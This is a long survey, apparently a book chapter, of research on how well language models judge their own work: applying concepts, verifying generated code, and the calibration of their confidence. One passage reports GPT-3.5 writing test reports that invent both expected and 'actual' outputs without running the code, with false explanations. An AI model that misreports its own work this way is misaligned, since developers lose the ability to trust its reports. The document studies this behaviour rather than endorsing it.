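These scores don't measure how well a model judges its own answers. Gemini got about 87% of the questions right, but if it claimed to be certain of every answer, it would be a worse judge of its own work than a model that got 60% right and was less confident in its wrong answers.

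### Stating a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared how well models define concepts with how well they use them, which the exams do not do. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to say whether an example fitted each concept, produce an example of their own, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

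The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, they still misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. The models also failed about 40% of both the production tasks and the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

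Mancoridis and colleagues argue that defining a concept is a good test of whether a person understands it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of what they can do. The paper relies on examples of mistakes that people would not make and does not measure how often people misapply the same concepts, so a human comparison group would strengthen the argument.

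A model that misapplies a concept could have a stable misconception or could be using the concept differently each time. To find out which, the researchers had each model produce an example that did or did not fit a concept, then asked it in a new chat whether the example fitted. A model with a stable misconception should agree with itself. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 2%, yet it misclassified 23% of the researchers' examples. Its own examples may have been easier to classify, but the contrast shows why a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence that it is right.

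When a model's two replies conflict, either could be wrong, and the test can't distinguish a careless mistake from a poor understanding of the concept. The models are also old now, and none of the concepts came from software. Still, the pattern matches ChatGPT's answer about coverage criteria, in which it defined subsumption correctly and then contradicted the definition.

In programming, *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models explain how to solve a problem, write the solution, and write test cases for it. The 200 problems came from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Another model marked the explanations against official ones, and official tests checked the code. A set of test cases counted as good if it caught every incorrect program that human contestants had submitted.

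Explanations scored up to 20 percentage points higher than code. Test writing followed a different pattern. It got worse on medium problems and improved again on the hardest, perhaps because medium problems have more special cases to cover. Explaining, coding and test writing are therefore partly separate skills. The gap between explanation and code is less certain than the code scores, because it depends on how strictly the marking model judged the explanations.

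A model's strength in one skill corrected its weakness in another less often than one might hope. Giving a model its own explanation before it wrote the code made little difference, whereas an official explanation helped a lot. The models' programs also passed their own tests far more often than the official tests. The pass rate was up to 40 points higher when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, but the difference was at most 5 points when a correct solution supplied the expected outputs. Much of the gap therefore probably came from wrong expected outputs that agreed with wrong code.

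Zhang and colleagues then asked models to judge individual test cases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged up to 90% of the official ones correctly, but all of those were correct, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. Rejecting wrong cases was harder, and when models misjudged their own test cases, they had mostly approved wrong ones. When models judged their own programs, accuracy recovered on the hardest problems, but most of those programs were wrong, so a model that always answered "wrong" would have been right most of the time.

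### When judging is easier than producing

A model that fails to produce an answer may still be able to judge one, but how much easier judging is depends on the question. Finding a list that causes an error in `largest` without a failure takes some search, while checking a proposed list takes only one trace. Checking a claim that no such list exists requires reasoning about every possible list.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference with very simple rules. They showed models 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". A model either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. The scores are F1 values, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of chosen words that fit the rule with the share of fitting words that the model chose. Some models also wrote the rule as a short Python function, which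 the researchers ran on the words.

| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words | Writing the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 | not tested |

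Every model that had to answer without reasoning was better at judging words than at listing them. The last column is the best evidence that a model can misapply a rule it understands. The smallest model expressed the rule almost perfectly, so when it listed the wrong words or misjudged them, it had the concept but failed to apply it. Letting GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 work through the words before answering removed nearly all of the gap. However, the rule was in the prompt, so the experiment did not test whether a model would have recalled it.

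Writing tests for code is harder because the model has to work out the expected behaviour from a description. The researchers used 164 short Python problems and 2,464 solutions, of which 1,560 passed a thorough set of reference tests. Four Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 when they judged single solutions. The tests these models wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions but rejected at least 94% of the wrong ones.

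A model that called every solution correct would get a judging F1 of 0.78 on this pool, because most of the solutions are correct. The 3B and 14B models scored lower than that, at 0.76 and 0.74, so by this measure only the other two (0.85 and 0.90) were clearly useful as judges. The comparison between judging solutions and writing tests is more reliable, since the tests rejected most correct programs.

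A further experiment showed that the 14B model was good at choosing what to test but bad at working out what the program should return. The researchers kept the model's inputs and replaced its wrong expected outputs with those of a correct reference solution. The share of test sets that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired sets still rejected 95% of wrong programs. Reasoning helped less reliably here than with the word lists. It raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

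Most of the solutions in the pool came from other models, so these results concern judgement in general. Chen, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing self-assessment. They had Qwen2.5 models produce ten lists of answers to the same question and then judge each entry. The filtered lists were no better overall than a single attempt, although filtering should have removed the bad entries if judging were easier than producing. The models judged their own entries barely better than chance. They had rejected wrong candidates chosen by the researchers much more easily, because the wrong answers a model produces itself tend to be ones it also judges to be right.

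## Can a model tell whether the code it wrote is correct?

Code is well suited to testing a model's yes-or-no verdicts on its own work, because researchers can check them by running the program. The model may approve a faulty program or reject one that works. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly, its mistakes were mostly approvals of faulty programs. Some newer models often reject working programs, and changing the question can shift a model from one kind of mistake to the other.

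### Three ways of asking GPT-3.5

In 2023 developers were building systems in which one copy of ChatGPT wrote code and another tested it, without checking whether the tester's reports were reliable. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined such reports in *Fight Fire with Fire*. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, write functions from descriptions in more than a dozen programming languages, complete 52 short programs that earlier researchers had designed to elicit insecure code, and repair 244 buggy programs. They used tests to judge whether the generated code was correct. Three experienced developers also read the repairs and checked the completions using a security scanner.

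On average, GPT-3.5 solved 57% of the code generation problems, 73% of the code completion problems and 70% of the repair problems. It then judged the same code under three prompts. The first was a direct question, such as whether the code correctly implements the description. The second was a claim that the code was wrong, which the model had to either agree with and explain or disagree with. The third was a request for a test report with a conclusion. GPT-3.5 did not run the code for these reports and made up both the expected and the "actual" outputs.

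When asked the direct question, GPT-3.5 wrongly approved 39% of all the generated programs, 25% of the completions and 28% of the repairs. These shares understate how often it missed faulty code, because they are percentages of all the code, most of which was fine. Of the generated programs, 43% were wrong, and the model approved about nine in ten of those.

The table below adds up the counts from all the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong programs that the model rejects and the share of correct programs that it approves. Guessing and approving everything both score 50%.

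| Task | Prompt | Wrong code rejected | Good code rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Direct question | 7% | 3% | 52% |
| | Assertion | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| | Test report | 3% | 2% | 51% |
| Completion | Direct question | 8% | 0% | 54% |
| | Assertion | 77% | 89% | 44% |
| | Test report | 85% | 66% | 59% |
| Repair | Direct question | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| | Assertion | 58% | 52% | 53% |
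| | Test report | 30% | 18% | 56% |

Yu and colleagues present the assertion as an improvement, and it did expose more bad code. By their averages, which give each dataset equal weight, it caught a further 25% of the wrong programs, 69% of the vulnerable completions and 33% of the failed repairs. It still missed 67%, 23% and 59% of them. (The table shows fewer missed repairs because the largest dataset, where the assertion worked best, counts for more there.)

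False alarms offset most of this gain. Among the completions, GPT-3.5 agreed that 10 of the 13 vulnerable programs were vulnerable, but it also agreed that 31 of the 35 safe ones were. Its agreement therefore doesn't help a developer tell vulnerable programs from safe ones.

In the test reports, about 75% of the explanations for wrong programs and failed repairs were inaccurate, even when the conclusion was right. In one case, GPT-3.5 had failed to remove an unwanted space at the end of a string. Its report correctly concluded that the program was buggy, but gave as the reason a false claim that the input -1 produced the output "0". A developer who followed that report would have looked for a bug that didn't exist. The reports did better on security, where all 11 explanations of real vulnerabilities were correct.

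When asked directly whether its code was correct, GPT-3.5 correctly judged 82% of its Go programs and 34% of its Ruby programs in the larger of the two generation datasets. It approved nearly every program in both languages, so it scored higher on Go because far more of its Go programs worked.

GPT-4 did better in a smaller repeat of the experiment. On the two sets of generation problems that both models judged, in Python and Java, GPT-4 rejected 26 of its 74 wrong programs and 13 of its 254 correct ones when asked the direct question. With the assertion, it rejected 46 wrong programs and 42 correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. With the test report, it caught only 3 of the 74 wrong programs. On security, GPT-4 still barely distinguished vulnerable code from safe code under the assertion, rejecting 12 of 15 vulnerable completions and 23 of 34 safe ones.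 Yu and colleagues say that their overall conclusion also holds for GPT-4. That is fair for the direct question, where GPT-4 still approved about two-thirds of its wrong programs, but it understates the gain from the assertion.

### Is a change of mind a contradiction?

When asked for correct code, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote code that it then judged to be wrong. Yu and colleagues call this a "self-contradictory hallucination", borrowing a term for two logically inconsistent sentences in the same context. They argue that the contradiction leaves developers unsure whether to trust the model as a programmer or as a reviewer.

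The label doesn't fit well. A programmer who rereads their own function and finds a mistake has not contradicted anyone. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-3.5 had to round each number up before squaring it, but wrote code that dropped the decimals, and correctly pointed this out when asked. By the paper's definition, a model with perfect judgement would "hallucinate" on every wrong program it wrote, because it would reject them all.

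When asked directly whether its programs were correct, GPT-3.5 rejected 642 of them, and 435 of those (68%) were wrong, compared with 44% of all the programs it wrote. Its rejections were therefore worth taking seriously, although they were rare. When it was given the assertion instead, 54% of the programs it rejected were wrong. Of the completions it flagged as vulnerable, only 24% were vulnerable, slightly below the share among all completions, so a developer would have done as well to ignore those warnings.

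Some replies contradicted themselves, which a change of mind between replies can't explain. GPT-3.5 wrote a working function to add up the cubes of the first n even numbers, then agreed with the assertion that the function was wrong and offered a "correct" version identical to the original. Its test report on the same function gave the expected output for n = 3 as 216, although the working beside that number came to 288. The function returns 288, so the report marked it as failing.

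### Wrong programs that look right

Some faulty programs are much harder for a model to reject than others. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied hard cases they call counterfeits, which are wrong programs that a model is fairly likely to write and that pass a weak check. For one set of problems, a counterfeit had to pass at least a tenth of the tests. For another, it had to run to the end and return a wrong answer. They collected counterfeits from three families of open models and mixed them with equal numbers of correct programs, so that guessing would score 50%.

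Two of the open models and GPT-3.5 scored about 60% and were heavily biased towards approving code, even though they reasoned in writing before each verdict and the open models' verdicts were majority votes over ten attempts. GPT-4 scored about 80% without this bias, but it judged only other models' code.

Gu and colleagues read verdicts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and describe several ways in which the models come to approve a counterfeit. Sometimes the judge misses a detail of the specification that the program also missed. One function had to check that every opening bracket has a corresponding closing bracket, but the counterfeit only compared the number of each, so it would accept `><`. GPT-3.5 approved it, although it handled the order correctly when it wrote the function itself. In other cases, the algorithm is sound and the judge overlooks a small error in the implementation. Sometimes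 the judge even identifies the fault but approves the program anyway. GPT-4 identified that a program ignored capital consonants, but approved it on the assumption that the input would contain only lower-case letters. The program failed one of the examples in the problem statement.

A further experiment suggests why such programs are convincing. The researchers removed the problem description and asked models to predict what a program would return. The models did much worse where a counterfeit misbehaved, and often predicted the output that a correct program would have given. In one case the function was called `correct_bracketing` and began like this:

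```python
if ")" in brackets:
    return False
```

For the input `()`, the code returns False immediately. GPT-4 reasoned that the closing bracket came after an opening one, so the condition did not apply. It relied on what the function was meant to do rather than what the code does, which would also lead a model to miss the fault in `largest`.

Gu and colleagues found that each model had about as much trouble judging its own counterfeits as other models', even though its own were plausible enough for it to have written them. The judges mistook counterfeits from weaker models for correct code as often as those from stronger ones. They did little better on problems they could usually solve.

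This seems to conflict with the word-list experiment in the previous section, where models rejected the researchers' wrong candidates much more easily than their own. But those candidates were not ones that a model had produced. Taken together, the two results suggest that a wrong answer is hard to reject when it is the sort of thing a language model would write, whichever model wrote it. (Whether models go easier on work that they recognise as theirs is a separate question, which comes up again with self-grading.)

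### Rejecting code that works

A model that approves too much could be made stricter, but strictness has its own cost. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The solutions were the benchmarks' own and the bugs mostly planted, so this is a test of judging code in general. In one condition the models gave only a verdict. In another they added an explanation, and in the last they also had to supply a fix if they had rejected the code. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems:

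| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% rejected, 2% accepted | 59%, 0% | 73%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26%, 2% | 34%, 1% | 36%, 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26%, 9% | 23%, 7% | 34%, 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36%, 7% | 31%, 15% | 49%, 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 17% | 87%, 7% | 84%, 6% |

The first figure in each cell is the share of correct programs the model rejected, and the second is the share of buggy programs it accepted. Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and all of them rejected more when they also had to offer a fix.

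Jin and Chen describe this as a trade-off, but it was a poor one for GPT-4o. With the longest prompt, it accepted four fewer buggy programs than with the shortest, but rejected 77 more correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, that would be worthwhile only if a missed bug did about 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

The prompts help explain why asking for an explanation did not make the models more careful judges. The models had to give the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about models that reason before they answer. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have made "no" seem like the expected answer.

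When models rejected correct code, they mostly claimed that it behaved incorrectly and rarely complained about its style. In 48% of 4,190 such explanations, the model alleged a logic error, often without giving an input that would reveal it. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as `<` where `<=` belongs), and in 12% it misread the description. Sometimes a model's explanation contradicted its verdict. When this happened with GPT-4o, it had nearly always rejected code that it defended in its explanation, while Gemini had usually approved code despite describing a defect in it.

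Running the code would expose many of these baseless rejections. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests, and overturned the rejection if, for example, both passed and behaved alike. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct programs that were rejected from 55% to 16%. Part of that drop follows from the setup, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which correct programs should pass.

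An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), also found that every model it tested as a judge underrated the correctness of code written by people. Models may therefore reject reference solutions because people wrote them, but that can't be the only reason, since models also reject their own correct code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write Python programs and then judge whether each one was correct, answering "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. The rates of wrong approval and wrong rejection below are calculated from their reported figures.

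| Model and benchmark | Programs that were correct | Wrong programs approved | Correct programs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 55% | 31% | 20% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 40% | 65% | 18% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 24% | 50% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 46% | 32% | 45% | 62% |

On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, Qwen3-Coder judged most of its incorrect programs to be correct. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, gpt-oss judged half of its correct programs to be incorrect. About 80% of gpt-oss's LiveCodeBench programs were correct, but its verdicts on them were right only about 55% of the time, so a developer would have been right more often by trusting every program than by following the verdicts.

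gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, and the researchers had suppressed this. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason raised its balanced accuracy from 62% to 68%. That is a real gain, for a median of about 1,100 extra tokens per verdict, but it leaves the model well short of reliable.

### Does the verdict follow the code or the question?

Yu and colleagues also reversed their assertion, so that GPT-3.5 had to agree or disagree that the code was correct. The programs stayed the same, and the verdicts changed a great deal:

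| Code that GPT-3.5 rejected | Told the code is wrong | Told the code is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Python programs (48) | 20 | 2 |
| Correct Python programs (116) | 31 | 0 |
| Failed Java repairs (58) | 40 | 5 |
| Successful Java repairs (106) | 62 | 3 |

GPT-3.5 seems to have tended both to agree with whatever the prompt asserted and to approve code. The tendency to agree would explain these results, as well as its answers to the direct question about generated code, where "yes" meant approval. But it can't explain the answers about repairs, where the direct question asked for one of two labels, "buggy" or "bug-free", and GPT-3.5 still chose "bug-free" for 94% of them.

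Rewording the direct question without suggesting an answer made little difference. GPT-3.5 rejected 11 Java programs when asked whether they correctly implemented the description, and 13 when asked whether they matched the requirements. Its scores also stayed steady over five runs with random sampling. Yu and colleagues take the rewording result as evidence of robustness, but that robustness holds only for neutral changes in wording. Individual verdicts could also have changed while the totals stayed steady.

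Newer models' verdicts also depend on how the prompt is worded. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, showed eight models identical code and asked whether it was safe or vulnerable, changing only the text around it. The wording could be reassuring, such as a request to verify that the code meets security standards, or alarming, such as a request to identify threats. The average effect of this framing was 33.2% on their measure of susceptibility, which compares verdicts under the two kinds of wording.

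The alarming wording made models catch more vulnerable code, but it raised false alarms by nearly as much, and the proportion of warnings that were correct barely changed. Models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often failed to identify the weakness. So the wording mostly made models more willing to raise an alarm and did little to improve their ability to find vulnerabilities.

Verdicts therefore depend on both the code and the question, in proportions that vary by model. For GPT-3.5 the question dominated. Reversing the assertion changed how many correct Python programs it rejected from 31 to none, while its balanced accuracy on that set stayed between 52% and 58%. GPT-4 responded to the code much more, and could gain from a sceptical prompt. A team that wants to use such a prompt has to try it on programs known to be correct as well as on faulty ones, or it will mistake a stricter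 model for a more perceptive one. (Prompts that send a coding agent to look for bugs raise the same issue.)

### Verdicts by the models of 2026

Newer models can often run the code they write, which should make it easier to judge. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a difficult task. Many applications depend on a library with a known security hole, and their developers want proof that an attacker could reach the hole through the application. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote 152 tests meant to provide that proof, running and revising each one as it went. The researchers inspected the tests and found that 84 (55%) worked.

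In 62% of cases, Codex correctly judged whether its test worked. GPT-5.1, which saw each test together with the logs from a separate run, was right in 68% of cases. Calling every test a success would have been right in 55%. GPT-5.1 recognised 69 of the 84 working tests but also approved 34 of the 68 that failed. When asked for its confidence, it answered "high" every time, so its answers could not help separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

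Kanchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 did better because it had real logs, while Codex relied on execution data that it had generated itself and might have got wrong. The gap was nine tests and could be due to chance. The logs were also hard to interpret, because many of these tests are designed to fail when they demonstrate a vulnerability. One test passed the attack input to the application and then threw an exception reporting a vulnerable library. But the exception depended only on the library's version number, and the logs did not show that the attack had worked. Even after the code has been run, a judge still has to know what such an exception means.

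The most recent test, from November 2026, used Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had each model review 90 patches that other coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a popular benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests. The models could read the whole project and write and run their own tests. They worked at low, medium or high effort, a setting that controls how much a model does before it answers.

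At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 65% and Haiku 78%. At high effort, the rates fell to 45%, 49% and 51%, although Sonnet's drop could be due to chance. Unlike the models in Jin and Chen's study, these reviewers seldom rejected correct patches, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews. They are better models and could run the code. Their prompt also told them to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, which may also have helped. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the stronger tests had caught, which GPT-3.5 rarely did in its test reports.

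These patches were deliberately hard cases, since each had already passed one set of tests. Shen and colleagues count about 17% of such Django patches as wrong in ordinary use. At the average rates across all nine settings, a review would lower that share to about 11% among the patches it accepted, which makes it useful as an extra filter but inadequate as the only one.

The reviewers may also have been right more often than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checks. A reviewer who accepted one of these patches may have read the bug report correctly but was still counted as mistaken. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, there was no longer reliable evidence that more effort helped any of the three models.

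## Does a model's confidence show when its code is right?

A reviewer that approves half of the faulty patches it sees can still be useful if it is less sure of those approvals than of its correct ones, because a developer can then check the patches it was less sure about. A numerical confidence can show this difference, unlike a yes-or-no verdict. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that models' confidence was often informative about whether their answers to factual questions were right. Results on code have been much weaker, at least for the most tested models.

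### Early success with factual questions

Kadavath and colleagues had models with up to 52 billion parameters answer trivia questions, do arithmetic, solve word problems and write Python functions. They recorded P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. The largest model was reasonably well calibrated when given 20 worked examples, and answers it gave a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

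Earlier results already suggested that code would be harder to judge. Showing a model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved its judgment a lot for short answers but less for programs. Small models could also get good Brier scores on programming problems, but only because nearly all their programs were wrong, so low confidence was usually justified.

Most of those models had learned only to predict text. Tian and colleagues tested chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, which companies had trained further on human ratings. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.14 when the researchers measured its confidence by how often ten sampled answers agreed, and 0.07 when it stated a probability with its answer. On science questions, stating a probability lowered the ECE only from 0.26 to 0.23, but giving four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.07.

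Stated probabilities did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as a user discards the least confident answers, on a scale where higher is better. On the science questions, ChatGPT scored 0.75 when its confidence was estimated by sampling and 0.76 when it gave four guesses with a probability for each. Asking for probabilities had mostly brought the confidence values closer to the model's actual accuracy. None of the three question sets contained code.

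### One token in a hundred

A model assigns probabilities to individual tokens, which don't directly measure whether the whole program is correct. In the function `largest` from the first section, the fault is a single token, the 0 in `result = 0`. Many programs set a variable to 0 before a loop, so a model may well assign that token a high probability even though it makes the function wrong.

Even if the model assigns a low probability to the crucial token, averaging over all the tokens can hide it. Suppose a function has 100 tokens, 99 with probability 0.99 and one with 0.30. The mean is 0.983. A function whose tokens all have probability 0.98 gets a lower mean, even though it has no low-probability token.

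The opposite mistake is also possible, because different correct programs, like different phrasings of an answer, share the probability between them.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes two programs that CodeLlama, an open model, wrote for the same task. One compared every pair of elements in a list and passed its tests, while the other compared only neighbouring elements and failed. The two programs had about the same average token probability.

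### Three kinds of confidence on three tasks

In 2024, Spiess and colleagues compared the main confidence signals on ordinary programming work, using GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older Codex, and the open model CodeGen2. The models wrote short functions from descriptions and filled in missing lines in 50 open-source Python projects. GPT-3.5 and Codex also repaired single-line bugs, which CodeGen2 could barely do.

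The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. When the average token probability of a completed line was above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time, so these probabilities were much too high. They were still informative, because only about a third of all completed lines passed.

Skill scores separate these two problems. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores before and after rescaling, where 0 is no better than the base rate.

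| Signal | Missing lines | Functions (HumanEval) | Functions (MBPP) | Bug repair (Defects4J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, product | -0.03 → 0.07 | -1.70 → 0.15 | -2.50 → 0.07 | -0.63 → -0.05 |
| Token probabilities, mean | -0.87 → 0.08 | -0.18 → -0.02 | -0.09 → 0.00 | -3.39 → -0.03 |
| Probability of "True", normalized | -0.15 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.14 | -0.11 → 0.11 | -0.30 → 0.04 |
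| Stated confidence | -0.92 → 0.00 | -0.24 → -0.05 | -0.17 → 0.02 | -2.72 → -0.09 |

Before rescaling, almost nothing beat the base rate. The product did worst on functions, which are longer than single lines, although GPT-3.5 got most of them right. Yet the same product was the best signal on HumanEval once rescaling had corrected its size. (Spiess and colleagues also tried the length of the code as a signal. It had no skill on HumanEval even after rescaling, so the product was measuring more than length.)

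Stated confidence, by contrast, carried almost no usable signal even after rescaling. Its skill score never rose above 0.02 in any of the 13 combinations of model and problem set. CodeGen2 was not trained to follow instructions, so asking it for a number is a poor test, but GPT-3.5 was and did no better. Tian and colleagues had found that stated confidence was often the better calibrated signal on factual questions, so a method that works there may fail on code.

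### What rescaling can and can't repair

Across all the signals, rescaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but only 18 of the 65 combinations of model, problem set and signal in the published results then had a skill score of at least 0.05. Many of the others showed the "bucket collapse" described in the first section. The useful signals had an average ECE of 0.05 after rescaling, slightly worse than the overall average, so choosing by ECE alone would have favoured the useless ones.

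A short derivation shows what was missing. If confidences are perfectly calibrated, answers with confidence $c$ are right a fraction $c$ of the time, and their expected squared error is $c(1-c)$. Averaged over all answers, this gives a Brier score of $p(1-p) - \text{Var}(c)$, where $p$ is the base rate and $\text{Var}(c)$ is the variance of the confidences. The skill score is then

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{p(1-p)}$$

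A calibrated model therefore has skill only to the extent that its confidence varies between answers. With a base rate of 33%, a skill score of 0.15 corresponds to a standard deviation in confidence of 18 percentage points, as if half the answers had a confidence of 15% and the other half 51%. That much variation would be useful to a developer. A skill score of 0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which would be too small to help.

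Spiess and colleagues also found that rescaling could need more than 64 marked answers before its skill score rose above zero, and that results kept improving as the number of answers grew into the hundreds. A curve fitted to one set of short functions worked nearly as well on another, with the average skill score falling from 0.14 to 0.12. But when a curve fitted to missing lines was used on functions, the score fell from 0.12 to -1.28. A team that gives a model a different kind of work would therefore have to mark new answers and refit the curve.

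A second study from October 2026, *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), examines how rescaling affects decisions. The researchers had seven models label existing functions as vulnerable or clean, or by type of defect. For CodeBERT, rescaling cut the ECE of one signal on the vulnerability task from 13% to about 2%. The researchers also had the model defer its least certain labels to a person, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining labels over every possible amount of deferral. That average was about 75% both before and after rescaling, compared with 63% for random deferral. The signal was already useful for choosing which labels to defer, and rescaling didn't improve it because the ranking stayed almost unchanged.

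Isotonic regression, a common method of rescaling confidence, can even do harm. It fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, so it can map many different confidences to the same value. If the threshold for accepting a label falls at that value, the choice among those labels becomes arbitrary.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Spiess and colleagues got their best result on missing lines by showing GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, and whether each had passed its tests, before asking whether a new completion was correct. They used the normalized probability of "True" as the model's confidence.

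| Examples in the prompt | Skill score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | -0.15 | 0.00 |
| Five chosen at random | -0.29 | 0.00 |
| Five most similar to the new case | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The gain from 0 to 0.15 is substantial. For comparison, Spiess and colleagues mention that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches. But the gain depended entirely on choosing similar examples, which requires a large store of past completions with known results.

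If a model's confidence becomes more accurate after it sees the results of five similar cases, that may not show that it can judge its own code. If five similar lines from the same project all failed, the next one is probably hard too, and the model could lower its confidence for that reason without finding anything wrong in the code. The difference hardly matters to a developer who just wants a warning, but to test for self-knowledge, researchers would have to compare the model with a forecaster that sees only the five results.

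### Small open models in 2026

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on code generation: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They computed six signals before a model wrote any code and 17 during or after writing. The 17 included token probabilities, the similarity of repeated attempts, and a separate model's estimate of whether the program would pass.

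One study measured how well each of 17 signals ranked failing programs above passing ones on two sets of short Python problems. For each model and problem set, the best signal had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, where guessing gives 0.5.

Even these figures are somewhat too high. The smaller problem set has only 164 problems, so chance alone can easily shift an AUROC by 0.05, and picking the best of 17 signals after seeing the results favours those that scored well by chance. The best signal for Qwen on that set scored 0.68, but the same signal scored 0.51 for CodeLlama and 0.50 for OpenCoder, so a threshold that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another.

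Signals measured before code generation began were mostly even weaker. On the smaller set, however, CodeLlama's uncertainty about the first token predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.70, slightly better than anything measured after it started writing. This uncertainty probably reflects how hard or unfamiliar the problem is, since the model hasn't yet written any code that could contain a mistake.

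On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that use software libraries, high token probability sometimes went with failure. CodeLlama's failing programs had an average token probability of 0.956 and its passing ones 0.943. Among the 10% of programs with the highest averages, none of CodeLlama's or Qwen's passed, compared with 6.5% and 8.2% of all their programs. This may be because some failing programs consist of repetitive or stock code, which is easy to predict token by token. Confidence varied much more among failing programs than among passing ones, as it would if only some of the failures were like this, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

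Rathnasuriya and Yang then looked at three things that might help. Instruction tuning, extra training on requests and good responses, raised models' confidence in programs that failed. OpenCoder's average token probability on failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and its ability to rank programs stayed near chance. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in failing programs also rose, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57, so a model can become more overconfident while getting better at discrimination.

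Rescaling had the same pattern of results as in 2024. It cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average token probability on BigCodeBench from 0.856 to 0.061, but always stating the base rate of 6.5% would also have scored 0.061. The highest skill score in any setting was 0.041.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also told each model to answer only if it was more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know", which carried no penalty. One task asked for a function that decides whether a number is the difference of two squares. Instead of abstaining, OpenCoder wrote a function that checked for a sum of two squares, which gives the wrong answer for 7, since 7 is 16 minus 9 but not the sum of any two squares. The researchers report the same tendency in the other models but don't give a rate, so it's unclear how often models answer wrongly when they could have abstained.

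### Confidence that code is secure

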